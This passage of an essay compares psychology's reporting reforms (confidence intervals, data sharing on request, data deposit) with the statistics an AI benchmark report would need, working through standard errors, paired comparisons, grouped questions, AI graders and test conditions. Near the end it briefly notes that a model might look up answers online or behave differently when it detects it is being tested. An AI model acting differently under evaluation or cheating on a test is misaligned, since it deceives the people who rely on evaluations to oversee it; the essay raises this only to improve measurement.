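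High compliance also doesn't show that a rule is good. In 2005 Psychological Science endorsed a new statistic called p-rep, which was supposed to estimate how likely a result was to replicate. Most of the journal's authors adopted it, but the journal dropped it a few years later after heavy criticism from statisticians and psychologists. Authors will evidently report a flawed statistic if an editor they depend on wants it. Anyone who writes a binding list for AI evaluations should expect to make similar mistakes and needs a way to remove items.

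### Intervals that authors print and ignore

A more basic objection to all these policies is that authors report the confidence interval because the journal requires it, but still base their arguments on the p-value.

Very few authors who published confidence intervals under Rothman referred to them when discussing their results. By 1990, the most common practice in epidemiology as a whole was to put intervals in the tables and write about significance in the text. At Psychological Science, 70% of articles from 2015 contained an interval, but only 6% used one to interpret the findings. That figure was 7% in 2020. Between 2016 and 2020 it never reached 10% in either journal, while more than 90% of articles in both continued to report p-values.

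Much of this evidence comes from people who wanted the policies to succeed. Geoff Cumming wrote the tutorial on intervals that Psychological Science recommends to its authors, and he helped assess every case here except the Psychonomic Society's. He had no obvious reason to make the results look disappointing. But the coding was strict, because an interval counted as interpreted only if the authors explicitly discussed it, for instance by commenting on its width. An author might think about precision without writing about it.

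In Psychological Science, the share of articles that discussed effect sizes rose from 17% in 2015 to 61% in 2020. Giofrè and colleagues are cautious about this increase because they counted almost any comment on the size of a difference or correlation as discussion. Still, it suggests that authors care about at least some statistics beyond the p-value.

Simonsohn (2014), in *Confidence Intervals Don't Change How We Think about Data*, looked at whether researchers take confidence intervals more seriously when they have no p-value. He used mediation analysis, in which researchers estimate how much of an effect works through an intermediate step, such as whether a film makes people aggressive by making them angry. The program that most psychologists used for it printed confidence intervals instead of p-values. Simonsohn read the ten most recent articles in the Journal of Personality and Social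 Psychology that cited the paper behind the program. In all ten, the authors checked only whether the interval included zero, and none discussed the size of the effect or the precision of the estimate. One team concluded that there was no mediation because the interval included zero, although it also included large effects.

Ten articles are a small sample, and all of them used the same method, but they show that removing the p-value is not enough to change how authors reason. Simonsohn points out that removing it could even make matters worse, because if authors report only that the interval excludes zero, a p-value of .0002 and one of .049 look the same.

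Rouder and Morey (2005), in *Relational and arelational confidence intervals*, defend authors who don't use confidence intervals in their arguments. Most intervals in psychology articles are for the average of a single group, which makes them a poor guide to the difference between groups. Rouder and Morey think it sensible to use these intervals only to show roughly how much the data vary, and to compare the groups with a formal test.

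This is a fair defence of many articles, and it suggests that part of the problem was what editors asked for. Authors can satisfy a bare instruction to "report a confidence interval" with one that doesn't bear on the main claim. But the defence doesn't apply to intervals around a difference or an effect. Simonsohn's ten teams had such intervals and still used them only to reach a yes-or-no answer.

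Others may avoid discussing intervals because they find them confusing. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a graph until two averages with error bars were just significantly different. Answers from 473 respondents suggested that many leading researchers seriously misunderstood how error bars relate to significance and did not properly distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors.

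The best reply to the objection is that readers can use an interval even if its author ignores it. In the invented experiment on 64 students, suppose the psychologist had printed only the difference of 2.5 marks, its 95% interval of 0.5 to 4.5 and a comment that the result was significant. A reader could divide half the width of the interval, 2.0 marks, by 2.0, the value of t that corresponds to 95% with 62 degrees of freedom, to get a standard error of 1.0. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives t = 2.50, which corresponds to p = .015. The reader couldn't calculate any of these values from "p < .05". Researchers who combine studies in a meta-analysis also need the standard error.

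Simonsohn doubts that intervals change anyone's thinking, but he does not object to reporting them. He expects most readers to ignore them and a few to appreciate them. He also notes that readers can usually calculate an interval from a complete test result, so printing one adds the most information when a paper reports little else. He thinks papers should always report averages and standard deviations, partly because they help others catch errors.

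There is also some direct evidence that intervals help readers. Fidler describes a study in which ecology students interpreted a statistically non-significant result from an experiment too small to detect an effect that might well have mattered. When the result was presented as a significance test, 24 of 55 students (44%) wrongly took it as evidence of no effect. With a confidence interval, 10 of 55 (18%) did. An interval that stretches from zero to a large effect makes it harder to believe that the effect is absent.

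But readers also misunderstand confidence intervals. In a second series of experiments, Fidler and her colleagues asked 180 first- and second-year psychology and ecology students what a confidence interval is. Only 22% chose the correct description, a range of plausible values for the population average. Only 16% knew that the interval gets narrower as the sample gets larger, and 73% wrongly thought that a 90% interval is wider than a 95% one. More experienced readers would presumably do better, though perhaps not much better, given the survey by Belia and colleagues.

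Requiring margins of error in model cards would be useful even if developers reported them without discussing them. If a new model leads a competitor's by one percentage point and the card gives a margin of error of three points, a journalist, customer or rival can point out that the lead is smaller than the margin. The rule could also require a sentence on whether the claimed lead is larger than its uncertainty. A reviewer can check that sentence against the reported numbers more easily than they can judge whether the developer has thought about precision in general.

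## The duty to share data on request

A reader who recalculates a p-value from the numbers in an article still has to trust those numbers. Suppose one of the 64 students had missed the final test, and the psychologist had typed 99 in the score column, a common code for missing data, and then forgotten to exclude it. The statistics program would have calculated t, the degrees of freedom and p from the same faulty column, so the three would match. Statcheck would pass them, but anyone who opened the data file would see a score of 99 on a 40-mark test.

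An auditor who has the data can also check whether a result depends on a few extreme scores or on one debatable choice in the analysis. The APA has long recognised this. Authors who publish in its journals sign a statement that they comply with its ethical principles, one of which forbids them to withhold data from competent colleagues who want to verify their claims. The only exceptions are data that would identify participants or that someone else has legal rights to.

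### What happened when researchers asked

In June 2005 Jelte Wicherts and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam unintentionally tested whether researchers complied with this duty. They wanted to know how far published results depended on extreme scores, so they chose 141 articles from the latest 2004 issues of four APA journals and emailed each article's corresponding author to ask for the data. They worded the request to match the APA's principle closely. The articles reported 249 studies, and the team expected to get 90 to 100 data sets.

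Over the next six months the team wrote more than 400 emails. They sent some authors detailed descriptions of the project, signed promises not to pass the data on, and their full CVs. Only 38 authors (27%) sent data, covering 64 studies, and the team never did the analysis it had planned.

Few authors refused. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) reports the responses for 49 of the articles, from two of the four journals. Of these authors, 21 shared some data, 13 never replied and 3 refused. The remaining 12 promised to send data but had not done so six years later. If the APA had counted only refusals, it would have found that 6% of these authors broke the rule, although 57% had shared nothing.

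Other researchers have made similar requests before and since, with similar results.

| Request reported in | Articles | Requests | Data received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | APA journals, 1959–1961 | 37 | 24% |
| 1973 | Four APA journals | 53 | 38%, including summary analyses |
| 2006 | Four APA journals, 2004 | 141 | 27% |
| 2015 | Four APA journals, 2012 | 394 | 38% |
| 2025 | Articles using one psychological test, 2018–2022 | 52 | 27% |

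*Are We Wasting a Good Crisis?* (Vanpaemel et al., 2015) reports the 38% figure. Vanpaemel and colleagues requested data after several scandals and failed replications had made openness a major topic in psychology. The rise from 27% to 38% may mean little, because they chose different journals, and the rates in those journals ranged from 25% to 48%. Some researchers had lost their data in computer crashes or when a collaborator left. Many said they had no time, and a few wanted payment. Nobody mentioned fearing that a reanalysis would find mistakes, but people would be unlikely to volunteer that.

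Many journals now require authors to state whether their data are available. In *Data is not available upon request*, Hussey (2025) tested whether these statements match actual data sharing in research that uses the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure, a computer test of automatic associations. The share of articles with a statement rose from 0% in 2018 to 100% in 2022, but authors did not become more likely to share. Authors sent data for 3 of the 18 articles (17%) that promised data on request, and for 8 of the 31 articles (26%) that had no statement.

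The numbers are too small to show that a promise makes sharing less likely. Hussey also asked for more than the Amsterdam team did, since he hoped to post the data publicly, though he offered to keep them private if authors objected. But he clearly didn't get the data through the statements. Some obstacles were predictable, such as authors who had retired, left academia or gone on maternity leave without handing over responsibility for the files.

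### Whether silence is a sign of errors

Wicherts and colleagues also checked whether the authors who withheld data had made more mistakes. They recalculated the p-values of 1,148 results that the 49 articles reported as significant and found 49 inconsistencies. The 28 articles without shared data contained about half of the results but 36 of the inconsistencies. All seven articles with a decision inconsistency were among those 28. If errors and sharing were unrelated, all seven would fall in that group about 1.4% of the time.

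The finding is consistent with the suspicion that authors withhold data because they fear exposure. But Wicherts and colleagues raise a more mundane explanation, that disorganised researchers may make more reporting errors and also be unable to find their files. In a survey they cite, only a third of 192 Dutch psychologists said that they archived their data.

The link between sharing data and having fewer statistical inconsistencies may not be real. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, reran the original team's analysis on its data and got the same numbers. But when they applied the analysis to 286 of the articles from the 2015 study, the link largely disappeared. They estimated that articles with shared data had 17% fewer inconsistencies (95% confidence interval from 47% fewer to 31% more), compared with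 56% fewer in the original study. Decision inconsistencies appeared in 6% of the articles with shared data and 8% of those without. The paper also cites three larger studies from 2017 that found no convincing link between open data and such errors.

An auditor therefore can't treat an unanswered request for data as evidence that an article is wrong. However, all of these studies counted only errors visible in the printed numbers. Nobody knows whether errors that can be found only in the data are more common in articles whose data weren't shared, because checking would require those data.

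### Depositing data before publication

The Amsterdam team blamed the low response on incentives. Preparing a usable file takes work, and authors gain nothing from it once their article is out. The team proposed that journals collect an anonymised data file when they accept an article, along with a codebook explaining what each column means, and publish both online.

For articles submitted from 1 March 2015, the journal Cognition required authors to make their data public before publication, in a form that others could reuse. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) examined 591 articles from before and after the rule took effect. It counted data as reusable if the files opened, seemed complete and were understandable after a brief look.

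| | Submitted before the rule (417 articles) | Submitted under the rule (174 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Article states that data are available | 25% | 78% |
| Data reusable, as a share of those articles | 22% | 62% |
| Data reusable, as a share of all articles | 6% | 49% |

Some of this increase would have happened anyway, since data statements were already becoming more common. After allowing for that trend, Hardwicke and colleagues estimate that the rule immediately raised the share of articles with a statement by about half. The estimate is uncertain because a new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time and the rule may have attracted authors who already favoured open data. The researchers found no sign that the journal's regular authors had left.

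The journal did not enforce the rule consistently. More than a fifth of the articles submitted under it had no data statement, although the editors knew of no author who had asked for an exemption. Some files labelled "supplementary data" contained questionnaires or other research materials. Compliance improved, and by the end of the study almost every article had a statement and about three quarters of the data sets were reusable.

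Hardwicke and colleagues then tried to recompute published results from the files of 35 articles, 30 of them submitted under the new rule. In each article they chose a fairly simple analysis, such as a t test, behind one of the main findings. They reproduced all the chosen numbers to within 10% in only 11 articles (31%) without the authors' help, and in another 11 with it. In the remaining 13 (37%), at least one number was still off by 10% or more, or they lacked the information to recalculate it.

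The errors were mostly minor. Of 1,324 values, 64 (5%) were off by at least 10%, and none of the discrepancies changed whether a result was significant. The team found no clear sign that any article's conclusion was wrong, though in three cases they couldn't tell. But a few errors were substantial. One article reported an effect of d = 0.65 where the data gave 0.23, and another used a faulty formula for its confidence intervals. Mistakes in the original analyses caused only 3 of the 57 problems that the team identified.

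A more common problem, accounting for 30 of the 57, was that the article did not describe the analysis fully. For example, one article reported excluding some participants, but the team could not identify them in the data file. An analysis script, the code that turns the data into the published numbers, would have answered many such questions, but only 18 of the 591 articles came with one. Without the authors' help, a successful check took 2 to 4 hours of work. The difficult cases took 5 to 25 hours, often spread over months of correspondence.

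The sample probably makes psychology look better than it is, because the team tested only simple analyses from authors who had already shared usable files. These authors also answered every request for help, unlike those in the studies of sharing on request. Most psychologists would presumably be less responsive.

A rule that requires deposit is easier to enforce than one that requires sharing on request, because an editor can see whether a data file exists before accepting the article, while the author still has a reason to supply it. A duty to share on request takes effect only after publication, when the author has little left to gain and the person asking has no power over them. A rule for AI should therefore require developers to deposit item-level results and scoring code when they publish a score. It should also require someone to open and check the files, because half of the articles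 under the journal Cognition's rule still lacked usable data.

### How much psychologists share now

Most psychology journals have not gone as far as *Cognition*, and most articles still come without data. In *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024) drew two random samples of 200 articles published in 2022, one from all psychology journals and one from the 50 with the highest impact factors. They counted only files they could open without contacting anyone.

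| Available without asking | All journals, 2014–2017 | All journals, 2022 | Prominent journals, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Analysis scripts | 1% | 8.5% | 14% |
| Both | – | 7% | 11% |

Data sharing has increased several-fold from almost nothing, but an outsider could still try to recompute the results of only about one article in 14. This overestimates the share, because articles counted even if they shared only some of their data. In the sample from all journals, 46% of articles stated that their data were available, but most of those offered the data only on request, usually without giving a reason.

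Estimates of data sharing vary with the sample. *A survey of experimental stimulus presentation code sharing* (2024) found data for 31.7% of papers and analysis code for 17.9%. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* cites a higher figure from a poll in which about half of the psychologists said they had made data or code public. Both could be true, since a researcher who has shared once can answer yes and still publish most articles without data.

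The largest test of whether shared data reproduce published results covers the social sciences as a whole. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske and colleagues (2026) examined 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and found shared data for 24%. They assessed 143 data sets, including some they had rebuilt from the original sources, and reproduced the results precisely for 54% of the corresponding papers and at least approximately for 73%.

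The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* reports that results were precisely reproducible for 75% of papers with both data and code, but for 11% of those where analysts had to rebuild the data set. Authors who share code may also be more careful, so the code itself may not explain the whole gap. The summary also reports that, among journals in the study, the share requiring authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

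Health psychology is well behind. *Adoption of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines within health psychology* (Toomey, Coyne and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of 19 journals in health psychology and behavioural medicine. A journal could earn up to 29 points for its rules on data, code, materials, preregistration and other practices. Scores ranged from 1 to 13, with a median of 6.

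The total score combines very different things, such as open-science badges and a willingness to publish replications, so the data rules are more informative here. Six of the 19 journals had no data rule that earned a point. Ten only required authors to state whether their data were available, and three required authors to make their data public or explain why ethical or legal constraints prevented this. None of the 19 required anyone to reproduce the results before publication.

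## Which statistics an AI evaluation report would need

Readers can check a t test from one printed line because they can recalculate the p-value from the t statistic and the degrees of freedom. They could check a benchmark score in much the same way if developers reported a few more numbers with it.

Government bodies have begun to publish advice on what evaluation reports should include. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July and gives outside evaluators guidance from nine countries and the European Union. Both cover how to plan and run a test as well as how to report it. A rule for model cards could be much shorter, because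 it only has to list what an outsider needs to check a score.

### A complete benchmark result

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 198 multiple-choice science questions, the same number as in GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. The model gets one attempt at each question and answers 168 correctly. A competitor's model answers 160 of the same questions correctly. A complete report would contain the following.

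| What the developer reports | In the example | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions and benchmark version | 198, none excluded | Whether the developer used the whole test |
| Runs per question | 1 | Which scores are possible |
| Score | 168 right, 84.8% | Whether the count and the percentage match |
| Standard error and its method | 2.5 points, treating the questions as independent | Whether it follows from the score and the number of questions |
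| 95% confidence interval and its method | 79.9% to 89.8%, the score ± 1.96 standard errors | Whether it follows from the standard error |
| Comparison with a named model on the same questions | 4.0 points ahead, standard error 2.2; 14 questions only the new model got right, 6 only the other | Whether the lead is larger than its uncertainty |
| Model version and provider | The exact version and the company that served it | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
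| Prompt and tool settings | Full prompt, temperature (how random the answers are), reasoning effort, no tools | Whether a rerun uses the same conditions |
| Scoring method | A program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key | Whether the marking was right, if the answers are available |

Readers can check the statistics with a calculator, but they have to trust the reported model version, settings and scoring method until somebody reruns the test.

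Others have already proposed the statistical items on the list. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that evaluations are experiments and that the people running them had largely ignored how other sciences analyse experiments. He suggested printing the number of questions beside each score and the standard error in parentheses underneath. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, in *REFORMS checklist template*, ask scientists who use machine learning for similar details, including how they calculated their uncertainty estimates. Authors must justify any item they omit, and a rule for model cards should require the same.

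### Checking the score and its margin of error

If the developer had reported 85.0% for a single run, the number would have to be wrong, because 168 right answers out of 198 is 84.8% and 169 is 85.4%. As the mean of ten runs, 85.0% is possible, since 1,683 right answers out of 1,980 give exactly that. It is also possible with three or four runs, but not with two or five. A reader therefore needs to know the number of runs to check whether the reported score is possible.

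With ten runs, however, the possible scores are only 0.05 points apart, so every percentage with one decimal is possible and the check can no longer detect errors. Developers who average many runs should also report the total number of correct answers.

The standard error in the example comes from the simplest formula, √(0.848 × 0.152 / 198), which gives 2.5 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Other methods give slightly different intervals. The Wilson interval, which contains the accuracy rates reasonably compatible with the observed count, runs from 79.2% to 89.2%.

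Developers should name the method they used to calculate a confidence interval, because a checking program that assumes a different method could flag a correct interval as an error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by members of the AAIMES Network, gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, but doesn't name the method. The simplest formula gives 76% to 90%, so a program that assumed this formula would flag the published interval. The Wilson method gives 74% to 89%, so the published interval is probably correct.

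The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval matters more on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the simplest formula gives a standard error of zero, so its interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that the usual intervals are too narrow. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which take a line or two of code.

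Error bars on charts need labels too. Arawjo complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error on each side, often without saying so. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. In the example, they would run from 82.3% to 87.4%, and a reader who mistook them for a 95% interval would think the result was about twice as precise as it is.

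### Comparing two models on the same questions

The new model leads its competitor by 8 questions, or 4.0 points. If the two models had taken different tests, their separate standard errors would combine to give this difference a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.8²), or 3.8 points.

But they answered the same questions. Both models got 154 right and 24 wrong, and these questions don't favour either of them. Only the new model got another 14 right, and only the competitor got the remaining 6. The paired standard error uses this information:

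√(14 + 6 − 8² / 198) / 198 = 2.2 points

The 95% interval for the lead therefore runs from −0.4 to 8.4 points, instead of from −3.4 to 11.5. It still includes zero, so even the more precise comparison doesn't establish that the new model is better.

Readers can't work out the paired standard error from the two scores. Suppose the scores were still 84.8% and 80.8%, but the competitor had got no question right that the new model missed. The split would then be 8 to 0 instead of 14 to 6. The paired standard error would fall to 1.4 points, and the interval for the difference would run from 1.3 to 6.8 points, which is fairly good evidence of a real lead. The models' separate intervals, 80% to 90% and 75% to 86%, would overlap just as much. Checking whether two intervals overlap, as the AAIMES Network does when it compares scores of 83 and 87, is therefore only a rough guide.

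A developer can supply the missing information by reporting the counts of 14 and 6 or by publishing item-level results. Those results need only list the score for each question number, so the question texts can stay private. Future models may train on any questions that become public. To compare its model with a competitor's, a developer also needs the competitor's item-level results, so each company that publishes them makes the others' comparisons more precise.

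When item-level results are missing, the ordinary standard error of one model can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are close on most tests. In the example, this estimate is 2.5 points, not far from the correct 2.2. But it is also 2.5 for the 8-to-0 split, where the correct figure is 1.4, so it can't replace the counts.

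### Related questions

The simplest formula assumes that each question provides separate evidence. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for instance because they include several questions about one passage or the same question translated into ten languages.

Suppose the 198 science questions came in 66 groups of three, each about a single experiment. A model that misunderstands the experiment may get all three wrong. If the model always got all three questions in a group right or all three wrong, the test would in effect have only 66 questions, and the standard error would be 4.4 points instead of 2.5. More generally, if each group has m questions and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, it would be 3.6 points.

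A clustered standard error adjusts for groups of related questions. Miller calculated it for some of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times the ordinary standard error. It was nearly twice as large on a maths test translated into several languages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. Developers can't apply one standard correction, because questions are much more closely related in some tests than in others.

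*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by drawing many small tests from a large pool of maths problems. Problems from the same template had the same structure but different names and numbers. A small model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when all 100 problems in a test came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary confidence intervals didn't widen, and about half of them missed the model's score on the whole pool.

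The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 when all 40 came from two projects. Qiu also found that adjustments for grouping fail when there are very few groups. With two projects, resampling whole projects gave 95% intervals that contained the score on the full benchmark 53% of the time.

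An outsider can't tell from the published numbers that a standard error hasn't been adjusted for groups of related questions. An unadjusted standard error of 2.5 points would be consistent with the score and the number of questions, just as an uncorrected p-value is consistent with its test statistic. Developers should therefore report the number of groups beside the number of questions, as Miller suggested, and state whether the standard error accounts for the grouping.

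### Accuracy on this benchmark or on questions like these

A language model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so developers often run a benchmark several times. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make answers as consistent as possible.

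Averaging several runs reduces this noise but doesn't add new questions. A developer who ran the 198 questions ten times and treated the 1,980 answers as independent would get an incorrect standard error of 0.8 points. The correct figure could be larger or smaller, depending on what the developer wants to estimate.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could equally well have been in it. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from the model's inconsistent answers, while uncertainty about generalized accuracy also comes from the test containing only some of the possible questions.

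The difference can be large. Suppose inconsistent answers account for a third of the variance in the example and differences between questions for the rest. These would be the standard errors:

| What the developer wants to estimate | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 198 questions | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Accuracy on questions like these | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |

A developer could correctly report either 0.5 or 2.1 points for the same ten runs. Nobody could calculate the 1.5 from a single run, because measuring how consistent the answers are requires at least two attempts at a question.

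Keller and colleagues compared three ways of estimating accuracy, using 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The first takes a simple average and calculates its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second, which they call the regression-free method, averages several runs per question and uses a different formula for each of the two quantities. The third fits a generalized linear mixed model to the answers. In a simple version, the gap between an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty determines the chance of a right answer.

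In NIST's *New Report*, all the methods gave similar scores on GPQA-Diamond but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average produced much wider intervals than the regression-free method because it included uncertainty about the choice of questions, which doesn't apply to a fixed set of questions. For generalized accuracy, the simple average was valid but had the widest intervals. The regression-free method narrowed them by using more runs, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

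The mixed model is more precise because it makes additional assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions. NIST notes that evaluators can partly check these assumptions, and that the method can help them spot faulty questions. For a mandatory report, the regression-free method still seems the better choice, since an outsider could repeat it in a spreadsheet, while recomputing a mixed model requires specialised software. A mixed model's estimates may also depend on which other AI models were in the analysis.

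Generalized accuracy also depends on an assumption that can't be tested with a formula. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population, but benchmark writers choose questions that seem interesting, difficult or easy to mark. Psychologists who recruit their own students also lack a random sample, although the wider population of people does exist.

Most readers still need generalized accuracy, because they won't ask a model those exact 198 questions. Wang gives a driving test with published questions as an exception. A rule could let developers choose which accuracy to report, as long as they name it. According to Arawjo, Anthropic has labelled some charts "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Resampling answers within each problem leaves the set of problems unchanged. If that was the whole procedure, the bars cover only accuracy on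 that benchmark, which few readers would work out from the label.

### Long agent tasks and AI graders

Tests of AI agents, which work through long tasks with tools such as a command line, tend to be small because each task is expensive to build and run. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and agents attempt each one at least five times. For an agent that succeeds 65% of the time, treating all 445 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.3 points. If the agent always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, repeating them would add no information, and the standard error for tasks like these would be 5.1 points. The true standard error lies between these two values.

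Wang criticises the published Terminal-Bench intervals for including only the variation between runs. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, recalculated the uncertainty for 26 agents, treating the tasks as a sample. Noise could explain the gap in 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard. Agents further apart are easier to distinguish, but moving up one place is weak evidence that a developer's agent is better.

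More runs help only up to a point. Miller considers a test with 198 questions, assuming that differences between questions and inconsistent answers both add uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models, the difference must be at least 13.2 points with one run and 7.5 points with ten. Even if answers were fully consistent, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 969 questions. Readers should therefore expect wide intervals from agent benchmarks, and a rule that penalised developers for wide intervals would discourage them from using some of the most realistic tests.

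AI graders introduce an error that none of these formulas include. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but developers often use another language model to grade open-ended ones. Suppose the science questions had been open-ended and the new model had answered 160 correctly, but the grader also accepted 8 of its 38 wrong answers. The developer would report 168 right with a standard error of 2.5 points, and these numbers would be consistent with each other. Extra runs wouldn't help if the grader kept making the same kind of mistake.

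The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing the grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Developers should report the size of that sample and how often the grader wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected an answer. An agreement rate alone isn't enough because it doesn't show whether the mistakes raised or lowered the score. The grader in the example agreed with the correct marking on 190 of 198 answers, or 96%, but all eight mistakes raised the score.

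### Where the analogy with APA style breaks down

A psychologist who reports a t test usually wants to know whether an effect could be zero. Readers of a model card are more likely to want to know how much better one model is than another, or whether a dangerous ability could be above some limit. Two different models are almost never exactly equally good, so few readers need a test of whether they are equal. A confidence interval for the difference is more useful than a p-value, and a mandatory list of statistics could leave p-values out.

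Readers who want a p-value can calculate one by dividing the lead by its standard error. In the example, this gives 1.8, or p = .07. An exact test on the counts of 14 and 6 gives p = .12, so a developer who prints a p-value should name the test. Model cards also contain many comparisons. Comparing a model with five competitors on 30 benchmarks produces 150, and if all the models were equally good, seven or eight of the differences would still look significant at the .05 level by chance.

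Test conditions are a bigger problem, because they can move a score by more than its standard error. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard, partly because its system stopped any task that exceeded its memory or processor limits. The company then tried six levels of computing resources. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous levels. Some of the gap came from spurious failures, but agents with generous resources also solved problems they couldn't solve with fewer.

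A model's score also depends on the program that runs it, which supplies its tools and determines when it stops. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three such programs. The same model's success rate differed by up to 8 points between programs, though with only 50 tasks, some of that could be chance. Even for a simple test like GPQA-Diamond, popular software packages use different prompts and temperatures, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*.

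Benchmarks also change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents. This suggests that comparisons are more reliable than individual scores when every model is tested under the same conditions. If a developer takes a competitor's score from the competitor's model card, the benchmark version or time limit may have been different. The developer's own card should therefore state who ran the competitor's model and under what settings.

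Developers can also raise a score by trying many prompts and reporting the best one. This resembles a psychologist trying several analyses and publishing the one that worked. A complete list of final settings won't reveal it. But trying different prompts is often legitimate, because a clumsy prompt can hide what a model can do. The international guidance recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and calculating the final score on a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total. On the 198-question test, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score and raise the standard error from 2.5 points to about 5. A developer with a small benchmark therefore has to choose between a noisier score and one that may be biased upward. Either way, the report should state how many prompts and settings the developer tried, and on which questions.

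A confidence interval cannot show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. NIST writes that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid. A rule can require evaluators to explain what the test is supposed to measure and why its questions are suitable, but judging that explanation requires knowledge of the subject.

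A model might also find the answers online, or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Someone would have to read the records of its actions during the test to discover that it had looked up the answers.

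## What AI developers and researchers report today

Researchers have read thousands of psychology articles to count how many omit confidence intervals. They have only recently begun to count omissions in AI evaluation results, and have mostly looked at test settings and documentation, so there is less evidence on how often developers leave out the number of questions or the standard error.

The largest count comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a network of AI evaluation researchers. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public scores, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked what information came with them.

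### A count of 102,000 scores

An Evaluation Card is a web page that shows the published scores for one model or benchmark, with warnings about missing information but no grades. To decide what to look for, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice. They also interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work.

Their basic reproducibility check covers only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's answer. For tests of agents, it adds the program that ran the agent, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A separate completeness score covers 28 fields, such as the benchmark's purpose, data source, scoring method and known limitations. The tool records whether a score came from the model's developer or from someone else. It also flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than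 5% of the scale.

| What Reuel and colleagues counted | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 | A blank may only mean that nobody copied the setting |
| Basic settings present when a developer and an outsider both reported a score | Developers 0.0%, outsiders 16.6% | Only 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% of 28 fields | Two thirds of the benchmarks had no documentation card |
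| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with only one reporting party | 98.2% of 49,865 | The database is incomplete, and "party" has a loose definition |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that differ by more than 5% | 51.9% of 181 | The threshold ignores chance |

The 96.5% measures missing settings rather than missing statistics, so it can't be compared with the share of psychology articles that lack a confidence interval. A record with a standard error and a result for every question would fail the basic check if it omitted the temperature, while a record with only a score and both settings would pass.

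### Where the scores came from

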